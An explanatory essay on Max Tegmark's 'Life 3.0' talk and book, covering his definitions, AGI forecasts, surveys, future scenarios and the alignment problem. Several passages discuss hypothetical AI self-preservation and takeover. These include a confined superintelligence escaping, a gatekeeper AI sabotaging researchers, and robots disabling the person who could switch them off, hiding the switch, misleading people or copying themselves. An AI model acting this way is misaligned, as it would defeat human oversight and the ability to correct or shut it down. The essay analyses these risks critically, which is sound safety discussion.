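# Max Tegmark's Talk at Google on "Life 3.0"

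## The talk and the ideas it starts from

On 5 December 2017 Google posted a one-hour talk that the physicist Max Tegmark had given to its staff about his book *Life 3.0: Being Human in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, published that August. The book is about what happens to people once machines can outthink them at everything, and what people should do about it beforehand. The talk was part of Talks at Google, which the company describes as a regular series that brings speakers from many fields to its campuses. The book was especially relevant to this audience because Google was building the technology it discusses. Google had bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, and in 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go.

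Google started a podcast of the series in August 2018, and Talks at Google (2018) explains that every episode comes from a video on the series' YouTube channel. Tegmark's talk does not seem to have been among the early episodes. He is absent from the first 52, most of which are listed in Play Podcasts' *Talks at Google*, and from that listing's episodes 59 to 94, which run to June 2020. The talk may have been released later. Google also published transcripts of some episodes, including Talks at Google with the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The best written guide to Tegmark's ideas is the interviews and lectures he gave on the same book, such as the Cambridge lecture of 29 October 2017 announced in Talks.cam's *Life 3.0* (2017). In an interview with the Michael Dukakis Institute that December, he pointed out that he had not called the book "Doom and Gloom 3.0", because he wanted people to see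 it as hopeful.

Tegmark was born in Stockholm in 1967, took his doctorate at Berkeley in 1994 and has taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) since 2004. For about 25 years he worked mainly on cosmology, testing models of the universe against maps of galaxies and of the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang. Outside the field he was better known for arguing that physical reality is a mathematical structure, an idea the mathematician Edward Frenkel called "science fiction and mysticism". In the 2010s he moved into machine learning. He explained the move to Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in an interview published by Davey (2017) in *Transcript*. He said that since his teens he had thought the two great mysteries were the universe outside and the mind inside, and that he was already giving his free time to AI through FLI.

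Tegmark co-founded FLI, a nonprofit, in 2014 and still leads it. Its founders held their first brainstorming meeting at his house and decided that AI was the technology that most needed their attention. FLI gives grants for AI safety research, so when Tegmark argues that such research needs more money, he is also arguing for his own organisation. He is open about this, and at the end of the interview with Conn he asks listeners to donate to FLI, among others.

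### Life 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0

The book's title comes from a scheme that sorts living things by how much of themselves they can redesign. Tegmark borrows terms from computing, calling the body hardware and calling skills and knowledge software. According to the reading notes in sive.rs' *Life 3.0*, the book defines life as a process that can retain its complexity and replicate. This definition doesn't require cells or carbon, so it can include machines.

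Bacteria are Life 1.0. They learn nothing during their lifetimes, so their bodies and behaviour change only through evolution. Humans are Life 2.0 because they can learn. Tegmark uses himself as an example in *Life 3.0*, an interview on Arizona State University's Ask Biologist podcast. He grew up speaking Swedish and later decided to install "an English-speaking module" in his brain. Learning is far quicker than evolution, since a person can learn a language in a few years and teach it to people they aren't related to. Tegmark credits the ability to learn with making humans the dominant species.

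Life 3.0 would redesign its hardware as well. Nothing like it existed in 2017. Such a machine might design a chip better suited to its own thinking, have a factory make it, move onto it, and then use its improved mind to design the next one. People can't do this. After eighty years of study, a person may still have a brain of much the same size and speed as before.

Tegmark acknowledges that the boundaries between the stages are blurry. The book puts mice at about 1.1, because they learn but pass on little of it, and he likes to call modern humans Life 2.1 because of pacemakers, artificial knees and cochlear implants. Bacteria are arguably less rigid than the scheme suggests, since many of them switch genes on and off as their food supply changes. The scheme works better as a scale than as three separate categories. The step that matters for his argument is the last one, after which whatever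 does the thinking can change as fast as engineering allows.

### Intelligence, and why physics does not forbid more of it

Tegmark defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals. He told Ask A Biologist that he chose such a broad definition because he dislikes "carbon chauvinism", the assumption that only things made of cells can be smart. By this definition, a pocket calculator has a little narrow intelligence, since it multiplies faster than any human but does nothing else. Machines lacked the breadth of a human child, who can get good at almost anything given time. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do any cognitive task at least as well as humans. Superintelligence is general intelligence far beyond the human level.

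Tegmark's definition of intelligence as "the ability to accomplish complex goals" gives no way to rank two things that are good at different tasks, such as a chess program and a six-year-old. The term AGI partly fills this gap by describing a machine that does at least as well as people at every task. "More intelligent than us" has a clear meaning only when one side does at least as well as the other at everything, and that is the situation Tegmark wants to discuss.

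Tegmark deliberately leaves morality and consciousness out of his definition of intelligence. A very capable system can be very good at reaching a terrible goal, which is why aligning machines' goals with human ones is so important to his argument. On consciousness, he remarked to Conn that nobody running from a heat-seeking missile would take comfort in the thought that it has no feelings. He does think consciousness matters for other reasons, such as whether it would be wrong to switch off a helpful robot.

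Tegmark expects machines to surpass people for a reason drawn from physics. A brain is made of the same elementary particles as everything else, and its intelligence comes from the pattern in which those particles move and process information. No known law of physics restricts such patterns to living tissue or limits them to the human level. In the interview published by Davey, he concludes that we have seen only "the tip of the intelligence iceberg".

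A critic who rejects this has to find something in the brain that a machine could not copy. The physicist Roger Penrose has suggested that consciousness depends on delicate quantum states inside neurons. In a 2000 paper in *Physical Review E*, Tegmark calculated that such states would last no more than about a ten-trillionth of a second, while neurons need a thousandth of a second or more to do anything. This is strong evidence against Penrose's proposal, but it doesn't rule out every other feature that a machine might be unable to copy.

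Still, "no law forbids it" is a modest claim, as one of Tegmark's own examples shows. On a visit to a hospital, he learned that a good friend had an incurable cancer. He observed that the laws of physics didn't make it incurable; people just weren't clever enough yet to find the cure. But people have been looking for a very long time. The physics argument likewise shows that superhuman AI is possible in principle, but any estimate of when it will arrive has to rest on something else.

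### Why learning from mistakes stops working

Tegmark frames the book around a race between the power of technology and the wisdom with which people manage it. So far, he says, people have kept ahead by making mistakes and then fixing them. They invented the fire extinguisher after fires had burned things down, and the seat belt, traffic light and airbag after cars had crashed. But as technology grows more powerful, the worst possible accident gets bigger, and at some point a single one could be too big to recover from. Tegmark puts nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and superhuman AI in that class, and told Conn that with these "we want to get things right the first time".

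Even where trial and error has worked, as it has with cars, many people have died. Harari, in his own appearance at Talks at Google, put traffic deaths at about 1.25 million a year, even after a century of lessons. Trial and error has worked for cars only because no single crash can kill everyone.

The weaker part of the argument is the assumption that the first serious mistake will also be the last. His own example of nuclear weapons doesn't entirely support it. The United States and the Soviet Union learned from a near miss when they set up their emergency hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown them how badly they needed one. AI may also produce near misses to learn from, if weaker systems fail in small ways before stronger ones can do serious damage.

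Tegmark himself partly relies on learning from mistakes, provided that they are made with systems too weak to do lasting harm. Asked whether researchers should work on present problems or distant ones, he answered that people who can't yet build a laptop that doesn't crash can't hope to control a superintelligent machine. Work on today's bugs trains the people and produces the methods needed later. His disagreement with a more relaxed engineer is then mainly about how well such lessons apply to more powerful systems. Trial and error is mostly enough if a powerful system fails in the same ways as a weak one, but the earlier lessons may be of little use if it fails in new ways, for instance because it is clever enough to work around the safeguards.

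He also wants to start early because some of the answers may take 30 years to find, even if they may not be needed until then. He doesn't want anyone starting "the night before" a team switches on something it doesn't understand. Biologists already contain dangerous organisms in the laboratory before anything escapes, and Tegmark told Ask A Biologist that AI researchers need the same habits.

Some people put the chance of superhuman AI at one per cent. Tegmark replies that they probably insure their houses against fires that are less likely than that. The comparison is a little off, because insurance pays out after a fire, and nobody would be left to compensate after the disaster he has in mind. The early safety research he recommends is closer to a smoke alarm, which is only worth buying if it works. Whether that research works is a harder question than whether the risk is large enough to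 care about.

### When it will come, and whether it will be good

Tegmark told Conn that he does not say whether readers should worry. He says leading researchers flatly disagree about when AGI will arrive, if it ever does, and whether it will be good for people.

Some researchers expected AGI within decades, and others thought it would take centuries or never happen. They also disagreed about the outcome, and the book names each camp. "Digital utopians" regard machine minds as the natural next step in evolution and expect things to go well. Tegmark considers Larry Page, Google's co-founder, the most influential of them. "Techno-skeptics" think superhuman AI is so far off that worrying about it now is silly. Andrew Ng, who had helped to start Google's deep-learning team, compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Tegmark belongs to what he calls the beneficial-AI movement, whose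 members think AGI could well come this century and could be the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, depending on the work people do first.

His practical conclusion requires only that the chance of trouble is too large to ignore and that some safety work is worth doing today, so it doesn't depend on settling either dispute. But the dates affect how urgent the work is, and he relied on polls to estimate them. He said the median guess at FLI's conference at Asilomar in January 2017 was some decades away. Those polled had accepted an invitation to a conference on beneficial AI, so they were not a random sample.

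Broader surveys from the period had similar results. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The combined forecast gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers within 45 years, or by about 2061. A repeat with 738 respondents in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, moved the date only to 2060. When Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the date moved up to 2047.

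These forecasts are less reliable than they look. The same survey asked when machines would be able to take over every human occupation, and respondents gave even odds of that by 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so a gap of nearly 70 years between the dates for tasks and occupations makes little sense. It suggests that the researchers were responding to the wording as much as forecasting. The 13-year fall in a single year is harder to dismiss, because the wording of that question had not changed.

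About 68% of the respondents in 2023 thought superhuman AI was more likely to have good outcomes than bad ones. But between 38% and 51%, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Tegmark's separate camps don't capture this very well, because many researchers seem to be both hopeful and fearful.

Tegmark's examples of machine ability were arithmetic, board games and a stick figure that taught itself to walk, each done by a separate system. As of December 2026, a single model can write software, argue a case and prove theorems. The strongest models often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Tegmark also used to point out that a child can recognise cats after seeing one, while a machine needed a great many pictures. Current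 models can often learn a new category from one example, though only after training on far more text and images than any child sees.

Whether current AI is already AGI depends on how strictly one reads "any cognitive task" in Tegmark's definition. On a strict reading, a single lasting weakness rules a system out. His contrast between narrow machines and broad humans no longer holds. AI is also closer to his Life 3.0, at least in software, since it now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. The hardware still depends on people, who run the chip factories and build the data centres.

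## Twelve possible futures and what survey respondents wanted

Tegmark says it is a trick question to ask what will happen if machines come to outthink people. In *Life 3.0* he contrasts superhuman AI with an approaching fleet of technologically superior aliens. People could do little about the aliens except wonder what was coming, but they would build superhuman AI themselves and can influence what they build. He therefore wants people to ask which future they would like, and he warns that they are unlikely to get it if they don't know what it is.

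Tegmark made the same point in a radio interview, Science Friday's *What Would An A.I.-Influenced Society Look Like In 10,000 Years?* (2017). When students come to his office for career advice, he asks where they want to be in ten years. He would be upset if they said only that they might have cancer or might have been hit by a truck. He thinks people approach AI this way because nearly all the futures they see in films are disasters.

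Nobody can choose humanity's future the way a student chooses a career. A country or company that holds back may lose to one that doesn't. Tegmark gives the example of the First Opium War, in which Britain defeated China, which had invented gunpowder but developed firearms less aggressively. Such competition can lead to a future that nobody wanted. People also often find it easier to agree on what to avoid than on what to aim for. Those who disagree about the ideal society can still agree that extinction would be bad, and much safety work requires no more agreement than that.

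### The twelve scenarios

To get readers thinking, Tegmark describes twelve ways the next 10,000 years might go. He says he chose them to span the possibilities, but that the list isn't exhaustive. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes each one in a sentence or two. The table below sorts them by whether superintelligence exists, whether humans survive and who is in control.

| Scenario | Does superintelligence exist? | Do humans survive? | Who is in control? |
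|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Yes, many of them | Yes | The AIs, which respect property rights |
| Benevolent dictator | Yes | Yes | One AI, openly |
| Egalitarian utopia | No | Yes | Humans |
| Gatekeeper | Yes | Yes | Humans, except that the AI blocks any rival to itself |
| Protector god | Yes | Yes | One AI, in secret |
| Enslaved god | Yes | Yes | The people who confine the AI |
| Conquerors | Yes | No | AI |
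| Descendants | Yes | No | AI |
| Zookeeper | Yes | Some | One AI |
| 1984 | No | Yes | A human surveillance state |
| Reversion | No longer | About 100 million | Humans, with medieval technology |
| Self-destruction | No | No | Nobody |

Reversion is much grimmer in the book than in Conn's summary, which mentions only a return to a pre-technological society "in the style of the Amish". In Tegmark's version, a superintelligence causes this return. An engineered pandemic cuts the population to about 100 million, killing close to 99% of the people alive in 2017. Robots then flatten the cities, and the AI finally blows itself up.

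In the interview published by Davey, Conn told Tegmark that each scenario in the chapter sounded nice until she reached the pitfalls. The pitfalls of the enslaved god, gatekeeper and egalitarian utopia scenarios are especially instructive because people are trying to stay in charge in all three.

### Locking up a superintelligence

The enslaved god is a superintelligence that people confine and put to work. The book opens with an example in which a secret team called the Omegas, inside a company, builds an AI called Prometheus and keeps it off the internet. Prometheus can send messages and documents only to a computer that the team controls. The appeal is that people would get the cures and wealth a superintelligence could produce and still run their own affairs. Tegmark thinks some AI researchers aim for this by default. He quotes Tom Dietterich, a former president of the Association for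 the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who said in 2015 that machines are our slaves.

Much of Tegmark's worry is about the people who control the AI. They could end disease and poverty, or they could set themselves up as gods and use everyone else for entertainment. Even if the first controllers mean well, their successors a few generations later may want something quite different. The arrangement therefore needs a form of government that stays decent for thousands of years, and nobody has designed one. The only organisation he can name that has lasted two millennia is the Catholic Church, which people criticise for changing both too much and too little.

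Things could also go wrong much faster. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, a 2026 review of expert opinion by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, warns of "snap coups". Whoever controls a superintelligence could overthrow any political or military authority, and that person might be an engineer who had planted a backdoor in the system.

Confinement also makes the AI less useful. Cautious keepers would use only inventions they understood well enough to build themselves, which would exclude the most advanced ones. If rival groups each had a captive AI, the one that seemed to be ahead would be tempted to strike first, and the one behind would be tempted to relax its precautions. The AI might also break out. The reviewer for *Publishers Weekly* thought Tegmark's call for research on controlling such machines was hard to reconcile with his admission that controlling them would be almost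 impossible. The criticism is fair when applied to the enslaved god, though Tegmark doesn't recommend that future.

If the AI is conscious, keeping it in a box amounts to solitary confinement. One remedy is to build it without consciousness, which Tegmark calls the zombie solution. He considers this a gamble, because if such an AI escaped and wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to experience anything. Another remedy is to let the AI enjoy its own virtual world in return for a little work. But it would then have a reason to want more computing power, and so to escape.

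### An AI that prevents all others

The gatekeeper is a superintelligence whose only task is to stop anyone from building another one while interfering as little as possible. Tegmark imagines it starting gently, by watching for attempts and spreading the idea that people should run their own lives. If researchers persist, it discourages them, then distracts them, and finally sabotages their work. It might even erase their memories of their progress.

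Under a gatekeeper, people would keep control of their future and be safe from a worse superintelligence. But technology could never advance past a certain point. If settling other star systems takes superintelligence, people might never leave the Solar System. The gatekeeper would also do nothing to prevent great suffering or even human extinction, since neither would produce a rival.

The AI would also have to keep its goal while it improved itself to superintelligence, and afterwards nobody could correct a mistake. The instruction to interfere "as little as necessary" leaves the AI to judge what is necessary, and an overcautious gatekeeper might shut down most of computer science. Anyone skilled enough to avoid these problems could probably give the AI a more generous goal. Tegmark's protector god has such a goal. It secretly prevents disasters and lets people feel that they are in charge.

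### Living well without superintelligence

The egalitarian utopia, which Tegmark takes from Marshall Brain's 2003 novel *Manna*, has no superintelligence. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so people can share it without anyone needing to own it. Brain extends this to physical goods. All designs are free, and robots build whatever people ask for and recycle the materials afterwards. Because some people would still hoard goods or land, the government pays everyone a monthly income to spend on products and rent.

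Nobody has to work in this future, and humans still run the world. Brain argues that invention would flourish, since Einstein didn't develop relativity for the money. The scheme works less well for land, because robots can't make more of it. Rents would have to determine who gets the best places to live, so this society keeps more of the old economy than it first appears to.

Tegmark raises two objections of his own. The robots seem fairly intelligent and do nearly all the work, yet people assume the robots feel nothing and need no rights. He compares this to the American South, where white people lived better because slaves worked for them. He also doubts that the society would last, because Brain never explains why people with such good technology haven't built superintelligence, and the novel contains two possible routes to it. One is Vertebrane, a network that connects people's brains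 through implants and might become superintelligent. The other is uploading, in which people copy their minds into computers and could then keep enlarging them.

Ordinary people may also have little control. Vertebrane's computers monitor what everyone sees and hears and can disable a person's movements if a crime seems imminent, which would give whoever ran the computers a power that no police force has had.

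### Whether the scenarios are complete, stable and open to choice

Tegmark's list is complete in the broadest sense, because it has at least one scenario for each combination of whether superintelligence exists and whether humans survive. Globaia's *How It Could Go* divides the possibilities more finely, mapping 26 ways that humans and AI might coexist. In most of them, people give up control.

More seriously, the twelve scenarios don't include a fairly ordinary future. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines. In the dominance doctrine, whoever builds superintelligence first can overpower everyone else. In the extinction doctrine, people lose control of it and probably die out. In the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much of human work, perhaps nearly all of it, but separate countries and a recognisable economy remain. Tegmark's enslaved god and conquerors scenarios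 fit dominance and extinction quite well, but none of the twelve fits replacement. The egalitarian utopia comes closest, but it abolishes property. Amadori and colleagues aren't neutral, since two of the four work for ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, but the omission is plain from Tegmark's own list.

Tegmark concedes that several of his futures wouldn't last. In the libertarian utopia, the AIs might merge, or the smartest might take over. Even if they respected property, they could gradually persuade people to sell their land. His calculation about nuclear war shows how hard it is to last 10,000 years. If the chance of an accidental nuclear war is one in a thousand each year, the chance of avoiding one for that long is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 0.005%.

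The same arithmetic applies to anything else that could end a scenario, such as a coup or a secret laboratory. A scenario would have an even chance of lasting 10,000 years only if the average yearly risk of it ending were no more than about one in 14,000. No human institution has lasted long enough to suggest that it could keep the risk that low. A superintelligence might, if it enforced the arrangement itself, but then people couldn't later choose a different one. The futures that leave people most free to govern themselves are therefore likely to be among those that end soonest.

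It is also doubtful that anyone could choose one of these futures as a whole. Amadori and colleagues describe how organisations might hand more and more decisions to AI for fear of falling behind less hesitant competitors. People could lose control this way without ever deciding to give it up. The *Wall Street Journal*'s reviewer called Tegmark's invitation to pick a future noble but naive. The invitation is naive if Tegmark expects a vote to settle the matter, but comparing the scenarios shows people what they would be giving up, and that could affect the smaller decisions along the way.

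Tegmark made his own preference clearer in a TED talk of April 2018, four months after Google posted his talk. According to the transcript on Amara, he examined only two of the twelve scenarios in the TED talk. He objected to the enslaved god scenario because power corrupts and the AI might escape. Some of his colleagues would accept the descendants scenario, in which AIs replace humans but carry on their values. He asked how anyone would know that the AIs really had those values, or felt anything.

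Tegmark then recommended an unconfined AI that treats people well because it shares their values. People could choose to live in a pious society or a hedonistic one, or among beaches and forests. In the book, the AI that rules as a benevolent dictator offers almost the same choices, dividing the Earth into sectors that people can move between. But everyone there also wears a bracelet or implant that lets the AI watch, sedate or execute them, and many come to find life pleasant but meaningless. On stage, Tegmark left out the bracelet and said that people would be masters of their own destiny. The AI in the book stops societies from attacking each other, but he didn't explain what would prevent such attacks in the future he recommended.

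### The Life 3.0 survey

FLI ran an open online survey to go with the book. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) presents the answers of the first 14,866 respondents. FLI asked them when, if ever, AI would outperform humans at all intellectual tasks, and whether that would be good. It also asked whether they wanted superintelligence, who should be in control if it arrived, what a future civilisation should strive for, and whether life should spread into space. Respondents could also say which of the twelve scenarios they preferred.

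One question was whether people would want an AI helper to be conscious. Tegmark had told Conn that the answer isn't obvious, because nobody need feel guilty about giving dull chores to a machine that feels nothing, but it might be creepy to live with one that constantly acted as if it had feelings. He suggested that owners might like a button to switch between the two.

Tegmark summarized the results in his TED talk. He mentioned only a recent opinion poll, but its topics match the survey's. He was struck that most respondents wanted superintelligence. They agreed most strongly that life should spread into space, and much less about who or what should be in charge. Some wanted machines alone to be in charge, and respondents disagreed completely about what role humans should have. He didn't name a favourite among the twelve scenarios. The agreement about space is less impressive than it sounds,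 because respondents could support spreading life without giving anything up, whereas choosing who should be in charge means deciding who loses power.

The survey's 14,866 respondents chose to take part. In a random sample of that size, chance alone would rarely shift a result by more than about 0.8 percentage points, but that margin doesn't account for the bias that self-selection can introduce. If 30% of the public wanted superintelligence and those people were five times as likely as everyone else to fill in the form, about 68% of the answers would be in favour, however many people responded. FLI's page also invited visitors to order the book, so it probably attracted people who already found the subject exciting.

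Pollsters can correct some of these distortions by weighting. GovAI's *Appendix B*, from an American survey about AI, gives raw percentages alongside percentages weighted to represent the country's adults. Weighting works for traits such as age, where the national proportions are known, but nobody knows what proportion of adults would volunteer for a questionnaire about superintelligence. The Life 3.0 survey therefore can't show how common an opinion is among the public. It can still show that some people hold views such as wanting machines to rule alone, and that people interested in AI disagree deeply about who should control it.

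FLI's page directed people to Conn's summaries, some of which describe how people feel about living in the scenario. Under the benevolent dictator, most people think the AI's rule is a good thing, while the humans in the zookeeper scenario "lament their fate". Respondents who relied on the summaries were therefore partly choosing between happy and unhappy people, whatever the system of government. Those who relied on them to pick reversion may not have known about the pandemic.

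### FLI's 2025 poll of Americans

Eight years later FLI ran a more conventional poll. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) covers 2,000 US adults, who answered between 29 September and 5 October 2025 after reading short descriptions of the main terms. In the poll, 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or at least not until it is proven safe and controllable. For "expert-level" AI, 40% wanted to wait for such proof and 17% wanted it never to be built. Only 5% wanted development "as quickly as possible". Most respondents (73%) supported slow, heavily regulated development, and 12% opposed strong regulation.

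This result is compatible with the 2017 one, though it looks like a reversal. Someone who wants superintelligence once it is safe would be in the majority both times. The 64% combines people who would welcome it later with people who never want it, and few respondents are likely to tell a pollster that they would prefer it before it is safe. The polls also reached different kinds of people, and ChatGPT came out between them, so they don't show how far public opinion has moved.

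The Future of Life Institute also had an interest in the result. It released the poll alongside its *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, in which Tegmark said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have reached that figure by subtracting the 5% who wanted the fastest development from the total. This counts the roughly 31% who chose neither maximum speed nor a halt as opponents. In 2017 he told Science Friday that he thought stopping technology was impossible, although a ban on one kind of AI is a narrower aim.

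Other pollsters found the public worried but more evenly divided. The Future of Life Institute cites an April 2025 poll by Quinnipiac University in which 44% expected AI to do more harm than good and 38% expected the opposite. In a YouGov poll that March, 40% expected a negative effect on society and 29% a positive one. These results suggest that the institute's wording didn't create the public's unease, though both splits are much narrower than 95 to 5.

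FLI's respondents most wanted international scientific organisations to decide how advanced AI develops, with national government agencies a very close second. They trusted AI companies much less, though these companies currently make most of those decisions.

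## The problem of giving machines human goals

In his TED talk, Tegmark recommended a future in which an unconfined superintelligence treats people well, which depends on the AI sharing their values. Tegmark (2017) argues in *Friendly AI*, an excerpt from the book, that the real risk is competence rather than malice. A superintelligence would be extremely good at achieving its goals, so people would be in trouble if those goals were incompatible with theirs. He thinks it could do terrible harm without being evil, just as people might flood anthills to build a hydroelectric dam without having anything against ants.

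On stage he used the West African black rhino instead, according to the transcript on Amara. He said people drove it extinct because they were smarter than the rhinos and had different goals, not because they were "evil rhinoceros haters". The International Union for Conservation of Nature declared the subspecies extinct in 2011. This case differs a little from the anthill, because poachers killed rhinos deliberately, for their horns, while other people were trying to save them. A species can evidently die out even when most members of the smarter species wish it well or don't care, if a few want something it has. Similarly, people might still lose in a world with many AIs even if most of them were friendly.

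Tegmark also argues that a superintelligence would prevail by definition, since intelligence is the ability to accomplish goals. This doesn't follow, because the result of a conflict also depends on what each side starts with. A chess engine that begins with only its king will lose to a competent beginner. He needs the weaker claim that the gap in ability could grow large enough to outweigh people's head start, which is plausible but not true by definition.

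### Learning, adopting and retaining goals

Tegmark divides goal alignment into three problems. A machine has to learn human goals, adopt them and retain them as it becomes more capable.

Human goals are hard for a machine to learn because people rarely say everything they want, leaving out whatever seems too obvious to mention. Someone who tells a self-driving car to reach the airport as fast as possible may get exactly what they asked for and arrive covered in vomit and chased by helicopters. To fill in what people leave out, a machine needs a detailed model of the world.

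A machine can also learn human goals through inverse reinforcement learning, in which it observes behaviour and infers which goals would explain it. If a firefighter runs into a burning building and saves a baby, she probably values the baby's life above her own safety, but she might have been cold or wanted the exercise. Tegmark hopes that many observations of many people would rule out the less plausible explanations.

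More observations may not be enough, because people often act against their own goals. A smoker lighting a cigarette may want to smoke, or may want to quit and be failing. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that a machine can't use behaviour alone to separate what people want from how badly they pursue it, and that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. The machine also needs some assumptions about how people go wrong. In practice, though, this part of alignment has become easier since 2017. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, and current ones can work out that a passenger in a hurry still doesn't want to get sick.

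Understanding a goal doesn't mean adopting it. Most people know what their least favourite politicians want without wanting it themselves. A weak AI can't understand the goals its developers want to give it, and a superintelligence might not let them change the goals it has. Tegmark fears that if an AI were rapidly improving itself, developers could have only days or hours when it understands them and still lets them change its goals, whereas parents have years to influence a child. Some researchers therefore work on "corrigibility", which means designing an AI that lets people switch it off and change its goals.

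So far the period has lasted much longer than he feared. Chatbots have been able to discuss human values fluently for several years, and their developers can still retrain them. This doesn't show when the period will end, but it has given people time to practise.

The third problem is whether an AI would keep its goals. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that an AI should protect its goals, because changing them would make it worse at achieving the ones it has now. In his example from *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a chess robot would resist anyone who tried to make it value checkers too, because it would then play less chess. Tegmark makes the same point by asking who would accept a brain implant that raised their IQ but made them want to kill their loved ones.

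Tegmark isn't convinced that this settles the matter, because a better understanding of the world can undermine a goal. Suppose programmers tell an AI to maximise the number of souls that go to heaven. It starts by encouraging compassion and churchgoing, then discovers that there are no souls. Its goal no longer refers to anything, and nobody has told it what to do next. He suspects that the goal "maximise the meaningfulness of human life" could fail in a similar way.

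He also thinks an AI might come to find its goals banal, much as people use contraception even though evolution shaped them to reproduce. This comparison fits the second problem better than the third. Evolution favoured desires that tended to produce children, but few people ever had the goal of spreading their genes, so they didn't abandon that goal when they invented the pill. The equivalent in AI is a system whose goals seemed to match the intended ones during training but were never really the same. The story about souls is a better example of a failure to retain goals, because that AI did have the goal its makers intended.

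By 2022 Tegmark had turned against the idea of giving a machine one perfectly defined goal, calling it "very wrong-headed" in an interview, *Max Tegmark on how a ‘put-up-or-shut-up’ resolution led him to work* (Wiblin and Harris, 2022). He preferred Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell's approach, in which the machine is never certain what people want and so has a reason to keep asking. It also has a reason to accept being switched off, because a person trying to switch it off suggests that it is doing something wrong. That reason gets weaker as the machine becomes surer of its own judgement. Tegmark described the approach as an open problem.

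### Whose goals?

Even a complete technical solution would leave open whose goals the machine should have. In the interview published by Davey, Tegmark asked Conn whether they should be those of Donald Trump, Hillary Clinton or ISIS. In *Max Tegmark*, the first episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that if everyone else avoided the subject, the decision would be left to "a bunch of dudes in some tech company", whose skill at programming AI doesn't qualify them to speak for everybody else's happiness.

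Tegmark proposes starting with "kindergarten ethics", the rules that nearly everyone already accepts, rather than waiting for a consensus. In 2015 a Germanwings pilot, Andreas Lubitz, killed everyone on board by telling the autopilot to descend into the Alps. The computer obeyed even though it had maps of the terrain. Tegmark says an airliner should refuse such a command, perhaps lock the cockpit door, and fly to the nearest airport.

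The same crash shows that even a simple rule based on a shared value can backfire. Everyone agreed that hijackers shouldn't get into the cockpit, so airlines strengthened the doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The stronger door also let Lubitz keep out the captain, who was trying to save the plane.

Tegmark told Wiblin that aligning a machine with its owner isn't enough, because the owner's interests may conflict with everyone else's. He wants "multiscale alignment", in which people, companies and governments also have incentives to act for the common good. Laws already provide some of these incentives. But he pointed out that tobacco companies held off regulation for decades after doctors had linked smoking to lung cancer, and a company with the most capable AI might be even harder to regulate.

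### The robot that saves sheep

A goal that seems harmless can also lead to behaviour nobody asked for. Tegmark illustrates this with a computer game in which a robot's only goal is to save as many sheep as possible from a wolf.

The robot can't save any more sheep if it runs into a bomb, so it has a reason to protect itself. Its usual path to the pasture may not be the shortest, so it has a reason to explore. While exploring, it may find a potion that makes it faster and a gun that can shoot the wolf, which gives it a reason to gather resources. Survival, knowledge and weapons all become subgoals because they help the robot save sheep, even though nobody programmed it to value them.

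Tegmark credits the argument to a 2008 essay by Omohundro, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed in his book *Superintelligence*. Omohundro (2016) gives a short version in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*. A machine whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play while it is switched off. He adds that his nine-year-old nephew can easily explain this to friends, while members of his lecture audiences have stood up red-faced to object.

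There are exceptions, such as an AI whose only goal is to destroy itself. The size of the goal also matters. The sheep robot needs only one potion and one gun, and it needs neither once the sheep are safe. Tegmark's more alarming example is a superintelligence whose goal is to play Go as well as possible. It could always use more computing power, so it might turn the Solar System into a computer, regardless of who lived there. This conclusion assumes that the goal can never be completed and that there are no limits on how the machine may pursue it.

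### The objection that machines did not evolve

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador rejected this kind of fear in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published by Scientific American in 2019. They argued that animals want to survive because natural selection removed those that didn't. AI never went through natural selection, so its intelligence can serve whatever goals people choose. They added that even in animals, a drive to dominate doesn't come with intelligence. Orangutans are clever, but they live mostly alone and the females don't seek dominance.

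Tegmark accepts much of this. He told Fridman that an AGI needn't have any survival instinct, and that the AI program AlphaZero has no concept of being turned off and so doesn't fear it. But the sheep robot avoids bombs without any such instinct, so showing that machines lack evolved drives doesn't answer the subgoal argument.

LeCun gave a better reply in an online exchange with Russell and others, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell described a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee, and a person who might switch it off before it finishes. If the robot has a button that disables the person, pressing it is the best move, however small the risk of being switched off. LeCun answered that nobody would be stupid enough to build such a robot without safeguards.

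Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of being switched off is *p*. The robot can expect 1 − *p* if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button, so it presses whenever *p* is above zero. If its designers add a penalty *c* for pressing, it can expect only 1 − *c* from pressing, so it presses only when *p* is greater than *c*. A large enough penalty solves the problem for this button. But a capable robot might also hide the switch, mislead the person or copy itself to another machine, and the designers need a large enough penalty for every such action, including any they haven't thought of.

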